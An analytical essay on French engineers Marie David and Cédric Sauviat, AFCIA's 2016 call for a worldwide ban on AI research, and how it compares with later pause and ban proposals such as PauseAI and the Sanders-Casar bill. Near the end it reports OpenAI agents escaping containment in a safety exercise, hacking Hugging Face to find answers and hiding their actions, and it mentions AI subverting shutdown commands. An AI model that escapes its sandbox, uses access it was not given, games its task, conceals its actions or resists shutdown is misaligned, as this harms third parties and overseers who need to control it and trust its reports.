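# Marie David's call to restrict or halt AI development, and the case for it

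## Marie David, Cédric Sauviat and the association against AI

Marie David and Cédric Sauviat are French engineers who argue that society should limit or stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI). They made the case in their book, *Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie* ("Artificial intelligence, the new barbarism"), a few years before ChatGPT existed. They reject ethical AI, the policy of letting the technology develop while principles, audits and rules govern its design and use. Sauviat also leads the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA), a campaign group that wants a law banning research on AI itself, whatever the system's size or use.

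### The authors and their book

Marie David and Cédric Sauviat both graduated from the École polytechnique, one of France's most selective engineering schools. According to the author notes for their book *La nouvelle barbarie*, David later ran several teams working on big data and AI in banking and insurance, so she has managed work on the kind of technology she objects to. Sauviat heads a company. He has campaigned for some years for a public debate about the consequences of AI and often speaks about it in the media.

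David and Sauviat appeared together before a parliamentary inquiry on 24 November 2016. Claude de Ganay, a member of the National Assembly, and Dominique Gillot, a senator, ran the inquiry for the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. Their report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017), lists Sauviat as an engineer and David as an engineer and *éditrice*, which can mean publisher or editor.

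The book came later, probably from Éditions du Rocher in 2019. In it, Sauviat and David explain how AI technologies evolved and then discuss the challenges they pose to human beings. The introductory examples are modest: geolocation, automatic replies to email, and shopping offers matched to a customer's tastes. The big digital companies say that all this is for our own good. Sauviat and David reply that AI differs from other technologies because it carries a philosophy. Its promoters treat the human being and the machine as equivalent, which makes it possible to imagine thought without a thinking subject.

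This complaint is concrete because machines already imitate people, and sometimes outdo them, in justice, medicine and the organisation of work. The authors fear that people will become passive, that human relations will break down and that democracy will lose its foundations. They grant that some of the new services are useful and efficient, but they object that the companies collect most of the gains while everyone else lives with the upheaval.

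They also deny that AI is a "direction of history" that nobody can revoke. Any proposal to stop AI depends on this denial, since there is little point in forbidding something that will arrive regardless of the law.

### What "AI" meant before ChatGPT

The news that de Ganay and Gillot collected gives a fair idea of what artificial intelligence meant to French readers in the late 2010s, who did not yet associate it with programs that write essays on request. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The same month Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, which posted racist messages within hours because users set out to provoke it. In May a driver died in Florida in a Tesla running on autopilot. Much of the excitement came from deep learning, a method in which layered artificial neural networks learn from large amounts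 of data.

These systems were narrow. The two rapporteurs, De Ganay and Gillot, observed that AlphaGo might be the best Go player of all time but could not talk or tell a cat from a dog. A more speculative argument accompanied the news, about the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which such narrow programs give way to a general intelligence that surpasses ours. The rapporteurs thought it made no sense to deny that this could ever happen, but they dismissed the short-term threat as pure fantasy.

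The philosopher Éric Sadin (2018) attacked society's obsession with AI in *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle*, subtitled "anatomy of a radical antihumanism", while the engineer Luc Julia (2019), in *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas*, told readers who feared wicked robots that the whole subject had begun with an immense misunderstanding at the Dartmouth conference of 1956. The mathematician Cédric Villani's 2018 report gave the government a national strategy. When David and Sauviat wrote about "AI", or when AFCIA asked for a law against research on it, the term covered recommendation engines, image recognition, machine translation and driverless cars, as well as a superhuman machine that did not exist.

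### The association

AFCIA filed its statutes on 18 July 2015, in a year when warnings about AI were multiplying. In January some 700 researchers and entrepreneurs had signed an open letter about its potential dangers, and in July more than a thousand people signed another calling for a ban on killer robots. AFCIA wanted far more than either group. The online directory Kananas, in its entry *Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (A.F.C.I.A)*, places it in Saint-Germain-en-Laye, west of Paris, under the registry number W783005723. Its stated purpose is to inform people about the dangers of AI and to lobby for a legal and permanent ban on AI research "in France and in every other country". (One word separates its name from that of the Association française *pour* l'intelligence artificielle, or AFIA, the learned society that promotes the field. AFIA's president, Yves Demazeau,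 addressed the same parliamentary inquiry in January 2017.)

At the 2016 hearing, AFCIA described itself as the only association to have identified AI as the heart of the problem, in a country with many groups critical of technology. It wanted a national campaign to break what it saw as the dominant talk of happy disruption, and it hoped to turn young people away from a technology whose short-term attractions they saw too easily. It expected opposition to AI to become violent eventually, and it wanted a reasoned, non-violent movement to exist before then. It also planned to translate its arguments, first into English, Chinese and German, because a purely French effort, it told de Ganay and Gillot, would only weaken the French economy a little more.

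The rapporteurs found Sauviat's case well constructed but his analysis excessive, "even unfounded". They took AFCIA's existence as a sign of an anxious climate, since they believed that no other country had a group like it. They also remarked on the association's website, which had background images from the films *Metropolis* and *The Matrix*. Contrary to AFCIA's position, the first of the fifteen proposals in de Ganay and Gillot is that parliament should avoid putting too strong a legal constraint on AI research. Both sides agreed that any rules should be international where possible.

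It is unclear what came of AFCIA's plans or whether the group still meets. Its directory entry on Kananas is undated and could easily describe a group that no longer exists.

### Who asks for what

A law can restrict AI by limiting its uses, so that a court or an army may not use a system that remains legal elsewhere. It can also regulate development, so that research continues under conditions, or end the research. AFCIA's programme, as de Ganay and Gillot record it, contains all three kinds of restriction, arranged roughly from mild to severe.

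The association would first require companies and laboratories to declare their AI research programmes, so that politicians could control them as they control atomic activities. This would regulate development without stopping it. Research could not be done in secret, and the state would have the information it needed if it later wanted to forbid a programme.

Then, if a political movement formed quickly enough, AFCIA would seek a worldwide ban on intelligent weapons, such as drones, and immunity for conscientious objectors. The ban would cover only one use of AI, but AFCIA hoped it could slow investment in the whole field. It regarded military applications as the main driver of AI research and pointed to the sums spent by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. This hope looks optimistic, because De Ganay and Gillot found that private companies, above all American ones,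 dominated AI research. A company that sells advertising or online shopping would still have reasons to continue its research if intelligent weapons were banned.

AFCIA also proposed a more radical measure, abolishing intellectual property in AI algorithms, on the reasoning that firms would lose the will to produce results they could not own. But by AFCIA's own account, an AI system depends on algorithms, data and calibration, the largely empirical skill of tuning a system until it performs well. Many of the algorithms were already open source, while companies such as Google DeepMind kept their calibration skill secret. If firms were investing heavily even though these algorithms were free, abolishing property in algorithms would not deter them much. AFCIA also spoke of putting *all* of the companies' research into the public domain. That might remove the commercial motive, but it would also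 give the best laboratory's methods to every other laboratory in the world, including military ones.

Another suggestion was to limit the computing power of AI systems, for instance by forbidding anyone to run an AI more intelligent than a mouse. AFCIA held that intelligence is the manifestation of a processor's computing power, whether the processor is a brain or a microchip, so limiting computing power would limit intelligence. It put the AI of 2016 at the level of a mouse, and expected AI to reach human level by 2025 and a thousand times that by 2030. The cap would therefore have frozen AI at about the level the association believed it had reached, a form of regulation that comes close to ending development.

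The idea is unfinished as a draft law. A regulator would have to turn the mouse comparison into a measurable limit, and AFCIA gave no figure. The cap also fits poorly with the association's own account of how AI works, because better algorithms and calibration can make the same chip more capable.

Up to this point AFCIA had spoken of what could be done, but it demanded a ban. It called AI research illegitimate and unacceptable, and called for the "pure and simple" prohibition of that research and of supplying AI systems to anyone, whether for money or free.

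The clause about supply goes beyond the purpose in the association's registry entry, which mentions research alone. A research ban would leave existing products on the market, and a supply ban would remove them. AFCIA justified the wider prohibition by the lack of choice. Anyone can decline to board a driverless car, but a customer cannot decline an algorithm that works out of sight, as when an insurer refuses a contract because software measured the applicant's heartbeat some days before. (It also opposed, on principle, any use of AI to alter human cognitive capacities. Interventions on the body it was content to leave to bioethics committees.)

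In the statement that de Ganay and Gillot quote, AFCIA condemns research that aims to create "suprahuman" artificial intelligences, or superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. But the statement calls for a worldwide ban on AI research in general. This broader ban rests on a premise AFCIA stated at the hearing, that all current AI research leads towards superintelligence, whether the researchers intend it or not.

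AFCIA's case depends heavily on that premise, and the inquiry heard evidence against it within the week. Claude Berrou, a professor at the engineering school Télécom Bretagne, told de Ganay and Gillot that more than 95 per cent of the scientific community was mainly interested in machine perception, such as recognising faces and scenes, and was not working on the faculties that let people imagine and invent. AFCIA could answer that these are the researchers who contribute without meaning to, since a method devised for photographs may later serve a more general purpose. That answer has some merit, but it is a guess about where each line of work will lead, and AFCIA offered no test for telling a dangerous programme from a harmless one. Without the premise, its worry about superintelligence supports a much narrower law than the one it asked for, and the broader law would have to be justified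 by the harm that ordinary systems do.

In their joint book, Sauviat and David are less exact than this. They conclude that AI should be limited or stopped, which could mean very different laws. A reader who accepts their account of justice and medicine could favor keeping machines out of courtrooms and hospitals while leaving laboratories open, or could favor a ban on research. It would be a mistake to read AFCIA's mouse or its patent rules into the book merely because the association's president co-wrote it.

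Sauviat's position is easier to identify than David's. He presides over AFCIA, whose registered purpose is a permanent ban, and he presented that ban to parliament. The author note in Sauviat and David describes his campaign more mildly, as an effort to start a debate. The two descriptions are compatible, since AFCIA also told parliament that it wanted to give citizens a basis for reflection. But the detailed measures are the association's, and he put them forward as its president.

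In November 2016, de Ganay and Gillot listed David as a member of AFCIA's *bureau*, the small executive committee that runs a French association. She therefore held office in a body created to obtain a research ban, and she sat beside Sauviat at the hearing where it asked for one. This is good evidence, independent of the book they wrote together, that she supported the ban at the time. It is weaker evidence of what she would propose herself, because the rapporteurs attribute every view in the hearing to "the AFCIA" rather than to either speaker, and no specific measure in David's name alone has come to light. Her author note does not mention the association. She may have left it by the time the book appeared, or she may have preferred to introduce herself through her work in banking and insurance.

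## Why they want AI stopped rather than made ethical

When Sauviat and David published their book, France already had an official answer to worries about AI. Cédric Villani, a member of parliament, had spent six months preparing the national AI strategy for the prime minister, and Villani (2018) devotes one of his six chapters to ethics. He wants to open the "black box", meaning a system whose decisions nobody can trace, through audits, evaluation by citizens and research on explaining what algorithms do. Engineers would study ethics during their training. Impact studies would look for discrimination, and people with a shared grievance about their data could more easily sue as a group. He discusses predictive policing and autonomous weapons separately, asking how humans can stay in control.

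All of this assumes that AI will keep developing. Villani calls it one of the keys to the world to come, and he wants France to triple the number of people trained in it and build a supercomputer for research. He does object to one kind of fatalism, the belief that California has set the only possible path and Europe can only join it late, but his remedy is for Europe to develop AI of its own. Sauviat and David go further and deny that anyone has to develop AI at all.

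On the day AFCIA appeared before the parliamentary inquiry, Flora Fischer of CIGREF, a club of large French firms, described the companies' version of ethical AI, "ethics by design", to de Ganay and Gillot. Designers would build values into a system from the start, test it at length before sale, as a drug company tests a medicine, and keep checking what it learned afterwards. AFCIA wanted a ban because nobody can follow the learning process in every detail. CIGREF granted this but saw it as a reason for testing.

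The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, chose ethical AI. They reject any "sterilising" use of the precautionary principle that would prevent AI research, and they propose a charter for safe, transparent and fair algorithms, with a national institute to lead the debate on ethics. They expect AI to augment human intelligence rather than compete with it. Parliament's science office adopted their report unanimously in March 2017. De Ganay and Gillot call AFCIA's analysis excessive, but they don't really argue with it in that passage. They mention the association in a list of alarming news, between the racist chatbot Tay and the open letters of 2015, without specifying which of its claims they found unfounded.

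### What "barbarism" means

I think "barbarism" in the book's title means a society that no longer needs people. I infer this from the complaint in Sauviat and David that AI allows thought without a thinking subject, and from the fuller argument that AFCIA gave parliament in its own name rather than either author's.

AFCIA told de Ganay and Gillot that AI raises three problems: whether humans can control it, what it does to the economy, and what sort of future it would create for humanity. AFCIA called the third problem fundamental and said it was why the association was founded. It borrowed from Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology, the idea of a technical system that endlessly seeks better performance. Such a system eventually excludes human beings because they perform less well. AFCIA also took from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt the idea that totalitarian regimes aim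 to make people superfluous, and said that AI has exactly this programme.

AFCIA also argues from human needs. People want the esteem of their peers and want to make something of themselves, and they get much of this by doing things for others. AFCIA thinks a machine that does the work instead destroys the needs it seems to satisfy, even though the free time it gives people looks like a benefit. If a personal assistant and a few robots can supply everything, people also stop needing one another.

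AFCIA objects to AI's aim as well as its consequences. It would still object if AI were safe and governments shared the wealth fairly, since it described a universal minimum income as a way of alienating the middle classes in a society without work. An audit can catch a biased or faulty system, but a system that does someone's job well, which is the kind AFCIA most fears, would pass.

### The argument step by step

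Put together, the case for stopping AI runs roughly as follows.

1. AI is unlike other technologies, because its promoters treat the human being and the machine as equivalent. Sauviat and David make this claim in the book.
2. People need to be useful to one another, and machines that replace them take this away. AFCIA argued this at the hearing, and the book's fear for human relations is close to it.
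3. People will hand over their work and their judgement, because they believe that the machine knows better or because competition leaves them little choice. AFCIA argued this too. The book shares the fear that people will become passive.
4. Nobody can keep an ever more autonomous system under control, or know what ethics a superintelligence would have. This comes from AFCIA alone.
5. Rules on use cannot prevent the harm, because much of it comes from AI that works as intended. This premise is inferred. Without it, the authors would have no reason to prefer stopping AI to regulating it.
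6. AI is not inevitable, so a society can refuse it. This is the book's claim about the "direction of history".

The joint book concludes that society should limit or stop AI. AFCIA draws the harsher conclusion, a worldwide research ban.

### Testing the steps

The claim about equivalence is stronger than it may sound, because even Villani, who favours AI, defines it as a programme to understand and reproduce human cognition. But people can use the products without accepting the programme. Villani points out that chess applications and online translation, which now seem banal, were once major advances in AI. Few people who translate text with their phone conclude that the phone is a kind of person.

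This is awkward for AFCIA, whose own view that intelligence is computing power is very close to the equivalence the book condemns. The two views are compatible only if what machines can do is separate from what people are worth. A machine might match all of someone's abilities and still be a bad replacement for that person. I find this defensible, but it moves the argument from what AI is to what society allows it to replace.

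The comparison with totalitarianism is much weaker. AFCIA argued that some researchers see AI as the next stage of evolution and so want to speed it up, much as the Nazis claimed to be helping nature and the Stalinists claimed to be helping history. At most, the justifications have a similar form. Those regimes murdered people they considered superfluous, which a firm does not do when it automates its accounts department. AFCIA also attributed the belief only to "certain" roboticists and researchers, which hardly justifies condemning a whole field.

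AFCIA's main example to support the claim that people will surrender their judgement was medicine. It told de Ganay and Gillot that a learning system works by statistics and always has a margin of error, and that its engineers cannot trace the causes of a decision, whereas a doctor can always explain a choice. AFCIA said that once doctors believe the machine is more expert, they will stop judging for themselves.

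Human doctors make errors too, as AFCIA admitted, so a patient would want to know which error rate is lower. De Ganay and Gillot compare cars this way. The fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 was the first in more than 209 million kilometres driven on autopilot, while American vehicles overall had one death every 152 million kilometres. A single crash is far too little evidence to prove that autopilot was safer, but this is the right kind of comparison. A doctor's explanation may also be a story made up afterwards in good faith.

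This reply doesn't answer the point about deference. A law can require a doctor to make the final decision, but if the doctor approves whatever appears on the screen, the hospital has obeyed the law without keeping any human control. This is the best argument I can find for the inferred premise that rules on use will fail. However, it depends on doctors' habits, which hospitals can try to change. For example, they could have doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the machine's, or measure how often doctors overrule it.

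There was already some evidence against the fear that people will stop needing each other. De Ganay and Gillot cite the sociologist Dominique Cardon, whose work suggests that using social networks does more to enrich young people's in-person social lives than to impoverish them. This only partly answers AFCIA, since a robot companion, unlike a social network, may not connect people to each other.

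### Jobs and control

AFCIA argued at length that AI would cause unemployment. It considered the usual economic reply, that new jobs replace old ones, obsolete because the human brain had never before had a competitor. It told de Ganay and Gillot that, according to several economists, robots would take 30 to 40 per cent of jobs within twenty years. Doctors and lawyers would suffer along with factory workers, and new jobs would not appear fast enough.

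The twenty years run until about 2036, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast was right. It was gloomier than some others of its time. The White House report *Preparing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), as de Ganay and Gillot summarise it, predicted that automation would raise productivity and wealth but said its effect on jobs was harder to judge. It predicted that low-paid occupations would suffer most and that the gap between highly trained and poorly educated workers would widen.

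AFCIA's point about the brain applies fully only to a machine that can do whatever people can. A narrow program competes with some of a person's abilities, as earlier machines did, so the old reply that new jobs will appear may still hold for it. De Ganay and Gillot themselves propose an ambitious retraining programme, but retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for, and AFCIA doubted that there would be.

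AFCIA named the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as people who took the risk of superintelligence seriously and wanted to solve the control problem before building it. It cited nuclear technology as a warning, saying that scientists discovered nuclear winter only around 1980, decades after the first bomb. But AFCIA went further than most people who worry about superintelligence, because it considered the control problem insoluble by definition. It said that giving a system more and more autonomy while keeping it under control was a paradox.

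I don't think autonomy prevents an AI from serving people's aims. A ship's captain has great autonomy in deciding how to reach a destination, but still takes the ship where the owner wants it to go. The owner can trust the captain with those decisions because the captain shares enough of the owner's aims. Whether anyone can give an AI suitable aims is a question for experiment, and AFCIA could not settle it by definition.

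An unsolved problem of this kind is a good reason to hold back the most capable systems until somebody solves it. A permanent ban needs a further reason. AFCIA's was that even a technical solution would not stop malicious use or prevent people from willingly subordinating themselves to machines.

AFCIA also argued that nobody can know a superintelligence's ethics, since a human brain cannot imagine one a thousand times more intelligent. But it confidently predicted that a superintelligence joined to a human brain would soon break free and dominate, which nobody can predict if the superintelligence's motives are unknowable. Not knowing its motives is still a reason for caution.

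### Would limits on certain uses suffice?

Laws on particular uses of AI could prevent many of the harms that worry the authors. A state can keep algorithms from deciding court cases. It can make insurers disclose when software has refused a customer, and give the customer a right to have a person review the decision. AFCIA mentioned an algorithm that calculates from a face how likely someone is to be a criminal, and a state can forbid the police to use it. AFCIA also feared that enhancing some people's minds and not others' would destroy the unity of the human species. A law on enhancement could address that fear without restricting machine translation.

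Hidden systems are hard to police, as the authors could reply, but so is hidden research. An inspector who cannot find an algorithm in a large insurance company will not find one more easily in a private laboratory.

Superintelligence is different because the danger might arise in the laboratory, before anyone had used the system. A limit on uses would come too late, so the law would have to restrict development, though not all of it. AFCIA's case for forbidding the rest depends on the doubtful premise that every line of AI research leads to superintelligence.

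The loss of people's usefulness is the harder case because no single use of AI causes it. One firm automates its call centre and another its translations, each for sensible reasons, and after twenty years there is little left for people to do. A regulator who judged each system separately might approve them all. This seems to me the best reason to want a broader measure than a list of forbidden uses. But that measure could be a tax on replacing workers, or a rule reserving certain occupations for people, and either would leave research legal.

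To get from here to a research ban, the authors must hold that society will end up using whatever researchers invent. Ellul's view that nobody steers the technical system would support this, but the book denies that AI is irrevocable. A society with the will to forbid AI research in every country presumably also has the will to forbid some uses of AI. The authors' best reply, though I have not found it in their words, is that research is easier to stop before companies, customers and armies depend on the results. AFCIA did say in 2016 that it would probably be too late in five or ten years. By that estimate the time has now run out, and this reply is much weaker for the AI already in use.

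### Cures, definitions and foreign laboratories

The most obvious drawback of a ban is losing the good that AI might do. Villani lists cancer detection among AI's new applications and devotes a section to health. AFCIA answered that there will always be positive examples, especially in medicine, but that they come with a loss of human control and expertise. It also doubted the companies' philanthropy, since their leaders praise AI's benefits from the top of the pyramid and would not want to join the people underneath.

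This argument does not address the patients who could benefit from AI. If a system finds tumours that doctors miss, banning it means that some people will die of them, whatever a chief executive's motives. The best available reply is that societies already give up medical benefits for the sake of dignity. French law, for example, forbids the sale of organs, though a market might save some lives. But that law still allows transplants, while a ban on AI research would leave no equivalent legal way to get the medical benefit. It would also end research on keeping AI under control, which matters a good deal if any country continues to build AI.

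A law to stop AI would also have to say what it forbids. Villani admits that AI is hard to define, describing it as a moving frontier with many methods, some of them decades old. The White House report of October 2016 described a similar difficulty. According to de Ganay and Gillot's summary, there was a consensus that general regulation of AI research was unworkable at the time. AFCIA traced the whole problem back to the writing of algorithms, but a law against algorithms would forbid most of computing.

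AFCIA gave no definition at the hearing. Its best reply would be that a law can limit AI's capability or computing power, whatever the method, as its own proposal to cap AI at the level of a mouse tried to do. Legislators could also forbid the aim of building a "suprahuman" intelligence, but companies could easily evade this by describing their aim differently, and it would miss the researchers who, in AFCIA's view, are heading there without knowing it. Either way, an enforceable law would be narrower than the ban AFCIA wants.

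The last objection is that research would move abroad. Max Dauchet, who chaired a French commission on research ethics in computing, warned de Ganay and Gillot about this on the day they heard AFCIA. His example was nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, which had also caused a fearful public debate in France. France's share of scientific publications in the field fell from 6 per cent in 2007 to 4 per cent in 2016, while China's rose from 11 to 47 per cent in about eight years.

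These numbers are weaker evidence than Dauchet wanted. When one country's share quadruples, the others' combined share has to shrink, even if fear plays no part. Dauchet himself added that France still compared well with China, allowing for population. AFCIA agreed with the main point, since it thought a purely French effort would only weaken France, and it therefore wanted a worldwide ban.

A worldwide ban needs the consent of the states that most want AI. Villani quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that whoever leads in the field will be "the master of the world". AFCIA answered that the race resembles the nuclear arms race and that countries must disarm in the same way. The comparison supports a ban less than AFCIA hoped, because nuclear treaties are a precedent for inspection and limits. They have limited the number of weapons and the number of countries that hold them, but several states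 kept their arsenals, and civilian nuclear research stayed legal almost everywhere. Governments now discuss international rules for AI. The French parliament's science office, OPECST, took up generative AI in July 2023. It analysed about ten projects for governing the technology worldwide, but a country can join such a project and keep all of its laboratories open.

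## How their proposal compares with later calls for a pause or ban

AFCIA asked parliament for its research ban in 2016, but calls to stop some kind of AI became common only in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May, 27,565 people had signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

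The same institute, an American think tank, released a much shorter statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures that month. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

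The French group Pause IA belongs to PauseAI, an international movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023. PauseAI (2024) calls for a ban on training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* explains how governments could enforce a pause. Maxime Fournes, a former AI researcher who became PauseAI's president in December 2025, explains the demand in an interview in Gresea's *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), an issue of a Belgian economic review.

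Trade unions, human rights groups and environmental campaigners launched the French coalition Hiatus on 7 February 2025, three days before an AI summit in Paris, according to its text *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde* (2025). Its founding manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, opposes the mass deployment of AI and demands a "drastic limitation" of its uses.

The newest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that US senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on superintelligence combined with a pause on "advanced" AI.

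| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Where | Who would enforce it | What would lift it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFCIA, 2015–16 | All AI research, and the supply of AI systems | Permanently | France and every other country | States, by law; no agency named | Nothing | AI makes people superfluous and escapes control |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories | The laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | The end of the period, which experts would use to write safety rules | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation |
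| 2025 statement, in Hardin | Development of superintelligence | Until two conditions hold | No place named | Nobody named | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Lost work, freedom, dignity and control; possible extinction |
| Pause IA and PauseAI | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Until they are safe and under democratic control | Worldwide, perhaps starting in the United States | Governments and an international agency | Proof of safety, and democratic control | Catastrophe or extinction |
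| Hiatus, 2025 | Many uses of AI | No term given | Aimed at French and European policy | "Democratic control"; no agency named | Nothing stated | Harm to rights, workers and the environment |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence; until rules exist for the rest | United States, with agreements abroad | A new federal agency | Nothing for superintelligence; working rules and reviews for the rest | Companies are losing control of AI |

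### A scan reader and a frontier model

Suppose a university team is training a small model to find tumours in medical scans, while a company is training a new frontier model, one that will be among the most capable in existence. Read literally, AFCIA's purpose would rule out both projects. AFCIA also demands an end to the supply of AI, which would stop the team from giving its finished program to a hospital.

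The 2023 letter covers only the company. Its signatories wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and they hoped researchers would make existing systems more accurate and easier to interpret. The scan reader would fit into that programme. The company could start training again after six months unless somebody extended the pause.

PauseAI's proposal would allow the university team's work, since it expressly exempts narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. It would stop the company if the new model had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or seemed likely to surpass GPT-4. An international agency would also have to approve training runs for models above a lower size, for example a billion parameters, which a small scan reader would not reach. Fournes told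 Gresea that he wants to redirect research towards specialised AI, and medicine was the first field he mentioned.

Sanders and Casar would stop the company at least until a new regulator had rules and a review process. If the model counted as superintelligence, the company could never build it. Sanders and Casar would probably let the university continue, although their summary doesn't define the "advanced" AI they want to pause.

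Under the 2025 statement, the company's project is legal unless it amounts to developing superintelligence, which Hardin defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The company could say that its next model will fall a little short of that. Someone would have to predict the model's abilities before the company trained it, but the statement doesn't assign that job to anyone. A limit on arithmetic operations is cruder, but an inspector can check it.

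Hiatus would allow both projects to train their models, because its manifesto is about how AI is used. It might object to hospitals using the scan reader, since it warns about handing over important health care functions to AI, but it also accepts that some specific applications may serve the general interest. Fewer public offices and schools would be willing to buy the company's product.

So only AFCIA would stop the university team from training its model. None of the later campaigns seeks to ban AI research as such, and Fournes explicitly says that existing systems and research should continue.

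### Does the American bill ban AI that already exists?

The American bill comes closest to AFCIA in severity, with a permanent ban and prison terms of up to 20 years. It also has a similar problem with definitions. Del Schlangen objects in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026).

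The summary's wording gives this objection a lot of force. Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Most definitions require a machine to be better than people. A system that only matches them across a broad range of tasks, which need not include every task, could well be on sale today. The sponsors were also inconsistent. The earlier announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise reported for the Associated Press that the bill covers systems that exceed human ability.

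The announcement also lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands among what the bill would ban, but in the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability. This difference matters a lot to a company that discovers the problem in a product it already sells. Better drafting could fix most of these problems, for instance by dropping the word "match" and giving companies time to correct existing systems. Redrafting would not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to punish developers for a danger that has not yet arrived, but the law already forbids building certain weapons, even if they are never used.

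Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, signed the 2023 letter but opposed this bill the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, and wants an AI agency, but he rejects a permanent ban that one country imposes alone. His position shows that someone can sign a pause letter without supporting anything like AFCIA's programme.

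### Enforcement

The narrower proposals are easier to enforce because frontier models need scarce equipment. Pause IA points out that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, only TSMC can manufacture those chips, and Nvidia designs the best AI processors. Governments could track these processors much as they track materials for nuclear weapons. But a university team working on a small model may need only a few ordinary processors, so inspectors enforcing AFCIA's ban would have to look for such work in every hospital and computing department.

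But a narrow pause might widen. PauseAI expects training costs to fall until someone could train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. At that point it would consider limiting progress in chips and the publication of efficient training methods. This is fairly close to AFCIA's idea of capping AI at the intelligence of a mouse. But AFCIA also suggested putting the companies' research into the public domain, which is the opposite of limiting publication.

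AFCIA wanted every country to forbid AI research. Pause IA thinks a pause could begin in the United States, or even in California alone, because the rest of the world is considerably behind. That now looks too optimistic, because the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. Fournes proposes a more plausible route, an agreement between the United States and China, which he thinks would be enough to produce a worldwide pause. He argues that China has an interest in a pause because it is losing the race.

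Pause IA also cites treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Its most interesting precedent is human cloning, which about 60 countries went on to ban wholly or partly after the United Nations adopted only a declaration against it. Pause IA knows of no confirmed case of a cloned human. This shows that a ban can spread without a binding treaty, but cloning a person is a single act that a law can describe in a sentence, and hardly any businesses depended on it.

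### Different reasons for stopping

Most pause campaigners fear that people will lose control of AI, and many fear that it will kill everyone. Fournes told Gresea that AI safety researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 30 per cent on average. He argues that even a tenth of that, 3 per cent, would justify an unprecedented effort. The average is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to enter the field. But his argument from the smaller figure still holds, since nobody would board an aeroplane with a 3 per cent chance of crashing.

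Sanders relies on recent incidents of a kind that AFCIA could only speculate about in 2016. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the main one. More than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

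AFCIA also worried about loss of control, but its main objection was that AI makes people superfluous, and safe AI would not resolve that. It therefore partly disagrees with the pause campaigners, who mostly like the technology. The 2023 signatories looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which humanity enjoys the rewards, and Fournes calls his movement pro-technology.

The proposals have some common ground. The 2023 letter asks whether we should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and Hardin lists the erosion of dignity among the dangers of superintelligence. The conditions for lifting a pause could also cover David and Sauviat's concern. Fournes wants society to decide, before anyone builds a general AI, who would control it and how to share wealth when nobody's labour is needed. Under the 2025 statement, a public that agreed with David and Sauviat could withhold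 its support indefinitely, even after scientists had solved the safety problem.

Gabriel Azaïs criticises the 2023 letter from a position much closer to the authors'. In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, Azaïs draws on Jacques Ellul, as AFCIA did, and objects to the letter's talk of nonhuman minds that might replace us. Azaïs argues that this story of a machine turning on its makers distracts from an existing danger, that people come to think and behave like machines because technical systems organise their lives. In Azaïs's view, a moratorium helps to integrate AI into society by reassuring people that someone is in control of the technology while its use keeps spreading.

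Azaïs is right about the purpose of the letter, whose signatories say they want society to adapt to AI and enjoy it. The charge of myth-making is weaker, because the signatories also asked about propaganda and jobs, which are ordinary worries, and OpenAI's agents really did escape. People can lose control of a machine and also become more like machines themselves, so one can fear both, as AFCIA did.

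Hiatus has different reasons. Its members object to the mining, water and energy that AI requires, to the exploitation of workers in poorer countries, to discrimination, and to the loss of skill in jobs from farming to the arts. They say little about superintelligence. Like David and Sauviat, they refuse to accept AI as inevitable.

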